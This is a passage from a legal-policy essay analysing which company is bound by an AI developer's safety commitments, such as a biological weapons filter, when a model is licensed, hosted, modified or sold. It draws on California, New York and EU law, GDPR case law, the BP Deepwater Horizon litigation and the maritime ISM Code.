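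The EU test has no revenue threshold. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, such as keeping technical documentation, although the Act relaxes several of them for open-source models. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Lab would therefore have safety duties in Europe even if it had no parent and earned only $100 million. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

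If Lab licensed M to Platform, which sold access to M in France, Lab would be the provider of M because it developed the model and supplied it for the European market. Platform would also be a provider, but only of the AI system, the Act's term for the service Platform had built around M. Lab's duty to reduce systemic risk extends to risks from the model's use, so once Lab learned that Platform had removed the filter, it would have to consider how to respond, whatever "deploy" meant in its own promise.

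Under Article 25 of the Act, a distributor, business user or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must usually give the new provider the information and access it needs.

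The article would probably not apply to Platform. High-risk systems are mostly those for listed uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and safety components of regulated products. A general chatbot does not become high-risk in this sense when someone turns off its biological weapons filter. But if Platform sold M as a tool for ranking job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties for that tool once those duties take effect, even if it left the filter on.

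Article 25 also covers only systems, not the models inside them, so selling M under a new name would not make Buyer its provider under that article. The general definition of a provider does not fit Buyer well either, because Buyer did not develop M, and "has a model developed" more naturally describes commissioning a model than buying a finished one. If Lab had already offered M in Europe, Lab would probably remain M's provider even though it no longer owned M.

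### Consortia, modified models and makers that exclude the EU

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets these rules. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the guidelines indicate whom the Commission is likely to pursue.

When several organisations develop a model together, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself can be the provider, depending on the facts. Suppose Parent, Lab and a university jointly built a model and Lab coordinated the work. The Commission would probably treat Lab alone as the provider, while New York might treat the whole group as one person because its members acted in concert.

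A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks in its guidelines whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company does not know how much computing power the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a fixed number based on the Act's thresholds.

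Suppose Lab trained M with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and Platform retrained it with another 6 × 10^25. Platform would become the provider of the new version in Europe, because it used more than the guide figure of a third of the original computing power, which is 5 × 10^25. It would probably not be a frontier developer in California or New York, where the threshold is 10^26 and the definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used". If M had instead taken 6 × 10^26 operations, Platform could retrain it with 1.5 × 10^26 and become a frontier developer in those states, while staying below the European guide figure, which would then be 2 × 10^26.

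Turning off a separate filter uses no training computation, so Platform might have made M far more dangerous to the public without coming close to any of these thresholds. Since the one-third figure is only a guide, someone could still argue that Platform had significantly changed M's systemic risk. But the filter was a separate program, so Platform changed the safeguards around the model, not the model itself.

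The guidelines also cover developers that exclude their models from the EU. If Lab supplied M to Platform in the United States and Platform built it into a product for the EU, Lab would ordinarily be M's provider. But if Lab had clearly and unequivocally excluded M from distribution and use in the EU, including inside other companies' products, Platform would become the provider. So one sentence in Lab's licence could transfer the statutory duties to Platform without Platform's agreement.

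An exclusion of the EU has to be complete. Meta withheld the licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family from people and companies based in the EU, but allowed European end users to use products containing the models. Because Meta expected this use, its terms probably fall short of a clear exclusion.

Where an exclusion does work, the new provider may struggle to comply. Platform would need to document how Lab trained M and summarise the training data, which Lab might refuse to disclose. It would also have to assess M's systemic risks while knowing less about the model than Lab does. Platform could avoid these duties by not selling its product in Europe, which the rule may be meant to encourage.

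### Who signed the code

The Commission's public list of signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice gives the everyday names of xAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, without naming a legal entity for any of them. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Which company signs the code matters because large developers often sell to Europeans through a local subsidiary. For instance, OpenAI's terms for consumers in the European Economic Area are with OpenAI Ireland Ltd, while American companies develop the models. The American developer is more likely to be the provider, since it can place a model on the market through a subsidiary. But if the Irish company were the provider and only an American company had signed, the Irish company could not safely rely on the code.

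The Act partly compensates for this by requiring most providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative must keep documents for the Commission, answer the Commission's questions, and end the arrangement if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. It has its own duties but does not become the provider.

### The example under each law

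The table covers a case in which Lab and Parent together have enough revenue for Lab to count as large, M exceeds all the computing thresholds, and Lab first supplied M to Platform for sale in both the United States and Europe. In the last column, Lab later sold all its rights in M to Buyer.

| Law | Lab | Parent | Host | Platform | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Bound by its own framework | Not bound, unless it initiated the training | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
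| New York, December 2025 version | Bound until the sale | Not bound, unless it acted in concert with Lab | Not bound | Not bound | Bound, on the broader reading |
| New York, from January 2027 | Bound by its own framework, and must register | Named in Lab's filing, but not bound unless it initiated the training or acted in concert | Not bound | Not bound | Probably not bound |
| EU AI Act | Provider of M | Provider only if it commissioned M and sold it under its own name | Not the provider | Provider of its own service, but not of M | Probably not the provider |

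Platform could become M's provider in Europe if Lab had excluded the EU or if Platform had retrained M extensively. In California and New York, it could become a developer only through a very large training run. Otherwise, none of these laws makes Platform responsible, as M's developer or provider, for the missing filter.

Lab may also be able to avoid responsibility, because SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act let developers decide most of what their frameworks contain and do not require this filter. If Lab's framework committed it to keeping the filter on wherever M was available, the state could penalise Lab for what Platform did. If the framework promised only that Lab would hand over M with the filter on, Lab would have complied and Platform would have no framework to comply with, so nobody would have broken either Act's framework duty. In Europe, Lab could not narrow its responsibility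 this way, because its duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act, not from Lab's own wording.

New York's Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for any resulting harm. If people fell ill, Lab could use that provision to blame Platform. But the provision refers to harm, injury and damage, so it would not help Lab answer a charge that it had failed to follow its own framework.

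## Whether commitments should follow control

Platform turned off M's filter and could turn it back on in minutes, but only Lab promised that the filter would stay on. It seems more sensible to put the duty on the company that can reach the switch, and the argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety commitment exists to prevent harm.
2. Only a party with the relevant power can keep it.
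3. A duty that rests with a powerless party prevents nothing.
4. Therefore the duty should lie with whoever has the power.

Control alone rarely makes a company the bound party today, so the argument that commitments should follow control is about what the rules ought to be. Reed and colleagues start from a similar idea: "Those who have control can be held responsible for what they control." They cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control at the same time. But Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility among the companies by each one's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, and keep the regulated business that uses the AI as the main responsible party.

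### Testing the premises

The first premise is mostly right, but commitments have purposes besides preventing harm. By making its promise, Lab also told customers what they were buying and gave regulators a statement to hold Lab to. A hospital that chose M because it trusted Lab might not have chosen it on Platform's promise, so moving the promise to Platform would make the hospital lose an assurance it had relied on, even if the filter stayed on. If preventing harm were the only purpose, a legislature could require the filter from whoever ran M, and Lab's promise would be unnecessary.

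Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as power and when a party must have it. Lab cannot set the filter now, but it could when it decided to give Platform the administrator account, and it can still end the licence. People often keep promises through others, as a builder does by hiring a roofer. If the relevant power includes choosing, instructing and dismissing whoever does the work, the premise is true, but it applies to Lab as well as Platform.

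AI models also sometimes act in ways that nobody chose, but European data protection authorities have refused to accept this as an excuse. Reed and colleagues describe a Dutch case in which the tax authority's automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection authority replied that an organisation that deploys such a system is responsible for using its output. On this view, an organisation exercises control by deciding to deploy a system, even if nobody chose what the system then did.

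The third premise is the weakest, because a duty can give a company a reason to acquire power or to keep it. If Lab were in breach whenever the filter was off, it might keep the administrator account for itself, or at least read Platform's logs. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point to a similar rule for nuclear plants, whose operators are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to provide adequate security. This rule gives operators a reason to improve security even though they cannot control saboteurs.

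A duty may come too late to do this. Once Lab has published M's weights, no duty will help it recover all the copies. But the prospect of breaching a duty might have persuaded Lab not to publish them.

The argument also has a gap, because its premises give a reason to put a duty on Platform but no reason to release Lab. Platform could have a duty to keep the filter on while Lab remains bound by what it promised. British financial regulation is moving in this direction. Banks must meet their regulator's standards whatever technology they use, and the UK can also designate a technology company as a "critical third party" and supervise it directly. In July 2026 Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of the year.

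### Binding a company that promised nothing

Making Platform take over Lab's promise seems unfair because Platform did not write it, agree to it or receive anything for it. If Platform had known it would have to keep the filter on, it might have asked for a lower licence fee. This objection comes more from ordinary contract law than from the debate about AI. The nearest equivalent in recent work on AI governance is Wang's complaint that developers want "authority without consequence". Wang means that a developer may restrict what a business does with a model without knowing the business's circumstances or bearing the consequences.

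The best reply is that Platform can owe a duty of its own without inheriting Lab's promise. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because courts judge carelessness by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver and cargo was lost. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo.

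A court could make the same comparison for Platform. Keeping the filter on would have led to some complaints and perhaps the loss of some customers among biologists, while removing it increased the risk of mass casualties. Platform would then be in breach of the general duty to take care, whatever Lab had promised.

This reply works well for safeguards against obvious dangers. But under it, Platform would not have to publish an annual safety report just because Lab had promised one, since a company can be careful without publishing anything. A negligence claim also normally has to wait until someone is hurt, and by then the filter has failed.

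Wang's proposal does not help Platform much either, because it lets developers keep strong authority over dangerous capabilities. Wang would probably let Platform decide which of its staff could use M, but not whether M should help design a pathogen.

### Divided control and joint controllers

Lab, Host and Platform each hold some of the powers over M, so no single company is "the controller". Control can also change quickly, since Platform could move M to its own servers over a weekend or give a reseller its administrator password. If the whole duty fell on whoever had control, the bound party might change several times a month. Reed and colleagues raise the part of this objection about divided control.

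The EU has faced the same difficulty in data protection. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides the purposes and means of processing personal data, regardless of who owns the computers. A company that only processes data on a controller's instructions, as many cloud companies do, is a "processor" and has fewer duties. Two or more organisations that decide together are joint controllers.

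Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, both under the law that preceded the GDPR, show how far this extends. *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) concerned a German education company with a page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its audience. A regional data protection authority ordered the company to close the page because nobody had told visitors about the cookies. The company replied that Facebook was responsible for the cookies.

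The judges held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook, even though it never saw the personal data. The company had given Facebook the opportunity to collect the data by opening the page, and it had helped to choose which kinds of visitor the statistics covered. The judges added that joint responsibility need not be equal, because organisations can be involved at different stages and to different degrees.

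*Fashion ID* (2019) divided responsibility by stage more precisely. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it. The judges held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, because it had chosen to install the button. It was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it did not control that.

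Similar reasoning would give Lab and Platform different duties. Lab would answer for supplying M together with an account that could disable the filter. Platform would answer for the period when it kept the filter off. Host would resemble a processor as long as it only ran the computers on instructions. If Platform gave its password to a reseller, the reseller would be responsible from then on, and Platform would answer for passing it on. The main problem with rapid changes of control would then be proving who had control at a given time, which dated logs could solve.

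Under the GDPR, people also do not have to work out this division themselves. Joint controllers must agree who will perform which duties, but individuals can exercise their rights against any of them. An organisation responsible for harmful processing may have to pay for all the damage, but can then recover part of the money from the others involved.

Data protection law gives less reason to expect fair results. The education company could not redesign Facebook's cookies, and its only effective option was to close its page. The German authority pursued the education company, which was within its reach, instead of Facebook, which had designed the tracking. An AI regulator might likewise pursue a small reseller because the developer is abroad or has better lawyers.

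In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), the communication scholar Martin Hilbert argues that everyone involved in an AI system should share responsibility. He separates the work into five layers: choosing what the model should optimise, training it, deploying it, using it and overseeing it afterwards. Each participant's share would depend on how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert lists investors as well as developers in the first layer, so Parent might bear a share if it helped decide what Lab trained M to do.

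Hilbert acknowledges that the size of each share is still unsolved. His scheme also fits liability for harm better than breach of a commitment. A court can divide damages 70–30, but the filter is either on or off, and a person who wants it restored needs to know which company must do so.

### Keeping a distance: BP and the Deepwater Horizon

If duties follow control, companies have a reason to avoid control. Lab could give Platform the administrator account, decline to receive the logs and claim it was no longer responsible. Reed and colleagues note that a business that monitors little can plausibly plead ignorance, while one that monitors closely learns of problems and must then intervene. In *Vedanta*, the court raised the same worry about parent companies.

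BP's experience in the Gulf of Mexico shows how a company can promise safety everywhere yet handle it differently at sites it does not own. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 170 in 2005, BP commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. Keith Ellison, a federal judge in Texas, recounted in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (Ellison 2012), a case brought by BP's investors, that the panel recommended a comprehensive safety system for BP's American refineries. BP went further and announced an Operating Management System for its whole business.

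BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, wrote that the system governed "every BP project, site, operation and facility". On 15 April 2010 BP published a review that described it as "a single framework for all BP operations to follow". Five days later, oil and gas escaped uncontrolled from BP's Macondo well in a blowout that killed 11 workers and led to the loss of the drilling rig, the Deepwater Horizon. BP was in charge of the well, but a contractor, Transocean, owned the rig.

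Investors claimed that BP had misled them because the system applied only to rigs BP owned. They alleged that contractors owned the rigs at six of the seven wells BP was working on in the Gulf in early 2010. BP answered that the system did cover contractors, who had to adopt BP's standards or show that their own were as good. BP said it would use a "bridging" document to close any gaps it found.

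In *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, Ellison (2013) found some truth in both accounts. BP's documents did not entirely exempt contractors' rigs from its Operating Management System, but "clearly treated" them "differently", since a contractor's own safety system normally applied on its rig. BP's head of engineering had testified that the BP system did not apply to the Deepwater Horizon. The judge thought investors could plausibly argue that a patchwork of supposedly equivalent systems was less impressive than the single system BP had advertised.

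He allowed claims about many of the statements to continue, but rejected claims about four that he found too general to mislead, including a description of the system as a "blueprint for safety". Similarly, a developer that writes "we take safety seriously across our business" faces less legal risk than one that writes "every model we supply has this filter".

Ellison was deciding only whether the investors' claims were plausible, and they never got a final ruling on them. In 2014, he refused to let people who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a group (*In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas). They had asked for up to $18.53 a share, based on losses after the explosion rather than on how much BP's statements had raised the price beforehand. An appeals court agreed with him in 2015, partly because some investors might have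 bought the shares even knowing about the extra risk. Investors who bought after the explosion could sue as a group over BP's low estimates of the spill. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse lists the case as settled, with a final judgment in about February 2017.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, also studied the relationship between the two companies. Its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 3* (2016) has a section on the "Operator/Drilling Contractor Gap" between work as people imagine it and work as they do it, and also covers Transocean's lack of written procedures and work instructions at the well. The board's investigators reported in preliminary findings in 2012 that the companies' bridging document covered six personal safety matters, such as protection from falls, but not loss of control of the well.

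BP could have made its full system a condition of hiring the rig, but it relied largely on the owner's system instead. The document meant to connect the two systems left out the danger that mattered most. Lab would make a similar mistake if it accepted Platform's assurance of equivalent safeguards without checking whether they covered biological weapons.

The best reply to the objection is to base the duty on the powers a company has or has given away, whether or not it uses them. Keeping a distance would not help Lab under that rule, because Lab would have to answer for giving Platform the account. BP's distance from the rig did not protect it from liability for the disaster either. In 2014 a federal judge in New Orleans attributed 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, which had cemented the well.

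The rule would still need limits. All parents have some power over their subsidiaries, as the UK Supreme Court observed in *Okpabi*, so a duty based on any unused power would make nearly every parent responsible for everything its subsidiaries do. It would be better to tie the duty to particular powers, such as setting the filter or closing accounts. Parent's power to replace Lab's directors would not by itself give it a duty over the filter, but its release committee would have that duty if it could veto the administrator account.

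### Controllers who cannot pay

Platform might be a start-up with a few employees and little money. If the duty moved entirely to Platform, Lab could reduce its own exposure by choosing licensees with few assets, and people injured by M might recover almost nothing. Kierans and colleagues warn that the harm from an advanced AI system could exceed even an entire industry's ability to pay. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that if the law made deployers liable regardless of fault and they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk, the possible cost could stop them from using AI agents at all.

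One answer is to separate the duty to act from the duty to pay, as international law does for oil tankers. A management company may be responsible for a tanker's safety procedures, but the registered owner is generally liable for oil pollution. The owner must also carry insurance if the ship holds more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo, so compensation for a spill does not depend on the manager's wealth. Similarly, the law could require Platform to keep the filter on and require Lab, or an insurer, to guarantee compensation.

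Insurance would not cover every loss. Kierans and colleagues explain that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. The cap helps victims receive some money quickly but does not limit the damage. A pathogen could cause far greater losses than any insurer would cover.

Platform's finances matter less before anyone has been hurt. A regulator that finds the filter off mainly needs to order Platform to turn it back on, which Platform could do even if it were nearly bankrupt.

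### Finding the controller: shipping's declared company

A rule based on control is of little use if outsiders cannot tell who has control. M's users see Platform's brand, but the contracts that determine who can change the filter are private. Kierans and colleagues argue that secrecy at AI laboratories makes it hard to verify safety claims or assign liability. Blycha and colleagues write that current technical standards can establish that an AI agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent.

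Shipping has a similar problem because one ship may have an owner in Greece, a manager in Singapore and a Panamanian flag. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which became compulsory for many ships in 1998, deals with this by giving each ship one responsible "Company". This is the ship's owner unless another organisation, such as a manager or a bareboat charterer (which hires a ship without a crew), has assumed responsibility for operating the ship and agreed to take over "all the duties and responsibility" under the Code. An Australian Maritime Safety Authority marine order reproduces this definition (AMSA, 2011).

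The Code thus requires both control and consent before responsibility passes from the owner to someone else. A manager does not become the Company just by running the ship. The definition also prevents the owner and manager from dividing the Code's duties in a way that leaves a duty with neither of them. Deutsche Flagge's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2018), a later text on the German shipping administration's website, keeps the same definition.

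If the operator is not the owner, the owner must report the operator's name and details to the country where the ship is registered. The Company needs a document certifying its safety system, and each ship needs its own certificate. Ships carry copies on board, so an inspector in any port can see who is responsible. A company that takes over a ship must obtain a new certificate for it, so a change of operator leads to an official check.

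This system has weaknesses that a similar one for AI would share. An owner can appoint a cheap manager and then refuse to pay for repairs, leaving the declared Company with a duty it does not have enough power to perform. Some countries also check the ships on their registers less carefully than others do. Port inspections compensate for some of this, but M does not have to pass through a comparable checkpoint, because Platform could serve customers in California from computers almost anywhere.

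A host could do part of an inspector's job by refusing to run a powerful model unless someone had registered a responsible company for it. Blycha and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI systems more generally. Under their design, an independent registry would link each system to at least one identified legal person, and software would check the system's authority whenever it acted. Businesses could refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

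The proposal is more ambitious than the ISM Code and much less tested. The paper promotes its authors' own architecture, and it lists the architecture's governance, resistance to attack and performance in practice as open questions. It also acknowledges that some participants will stay outside the architecture. A company that wanted to run M without a filter would have an obvious reason to stay outside.

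New York's new ownership disclosures will help outsiders identify a developer's legal name and owners, but they do not show who can turn off a filter.

### Four rules applied to M

Four possible rules for Lab's promise follow from these arguments. The table shows which company would be in breach under each rule if Platform turns off the filter, and if Lab instead sells M outright and Buyer removes the filter. In both cases, Lab has promised to keep the filter on wherever M is available.

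| Rule | Platform turns off the filter | Buyer removes the filter | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promisor only | Lab | Lab | The company that can restore the filter owes nothing |
| Controller only | Platform | Buyer | Lab can shed its promise by giving up control |
| Both jointly | Lab and Platform | Lab and Buyer | Each may leave the work to the other |
| Declared entity | The company on the register | Lab, until Buyer accepts the duty | The declaration may be false or out of date |

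The **promisor-only** rule is closest to current law on voluntary commitments. It is fair to Platform and easy to apply, since anyone can see who made the promise. It also gives Lab a reason to choose its licensees carefully. But after an outright sale, Lab could be in breach for years over a filter it could not restore, and the commitment would not bind Buyer.

**A controller-only rule** puts the duty on the company that can act fastest. Its great weakness is that Lab could escape the duty by giving away the account, perhaps to a licensee that it knew cared less about safety. It is also unclear whom the rule binds if Platform controls the filter and Host controls the computers. A regulator that had to choose one would probably choose Platform, and Host could then keep running M without a filter even after learning of the danger.

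**Joint responsibility** keeps Lab from escaping its commitments and gives the public two companies to pursue. But Lab may assume that Platform is checking the filter, while Platform assumes that Lab would object if anything were wrong. Responsibility could also extend too far. If "controller" included everyone who could stop M, Host would be responsible for the filter too, and cloud companies might respond by inspecting their customers' private data or refusing to host unfamiliar developers.

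Giving the companies different duties would reduce both problems. Platform could have a strict duty to keep the filter running, and Lab could have a duty to take care in choosing and checking Platform. The two duties might differ less in practice. Reed and colleagues find that European and British rules requiring a particular outcome often become something like due diligence rules, because regulators give credit to businesses that follow their guidance.

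Under the **declared entity** rule, Lab would name itself in a public register when it made the promise. It could later transfer the duty to Platform with an entry such as this:

> From 1 March, Platform is responsible for running Model M's biological weapons filter whenever the model is available. Platform has accepted this responsibility and received control of the filter settings, user accounts and usage logs. The next update to this record is due within seven days of any change in these powers.

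A regulator could see from this entry whom to call, and Platform could not object that someone else had made the promise for it. If Platform gave its account to a reseller on 10 March, Platform would have until 17 March to report the change and would remain responsible until the reseller accepted the duty. A private flow-down clause could impose the same duty on the reseller, but outsiders would not see the clause.

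The register could still be wrong. Lab might name Platform while secretly keeping the only working password, or create a subsidiary with no staff and name that. Platform might fail to report the reseller. A regulator that relied on the register would pursue the wrong company and overlook the one able to restore the filter.

The declaration would therefore need to be a default that evidence could override. A company that had the power to set the filter would owe the duty even if the register named someone else, and a company that falsely accepted responsibility would still be bound by its acceptance. These rules would bring back some of the disputes about control that the register was meant to avoid, but only where the entry was wrong. Someone would also have to check the entries, for instance by asking Platform to turn the filter off and on in a test environment before accepting that it had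 the power to do so.
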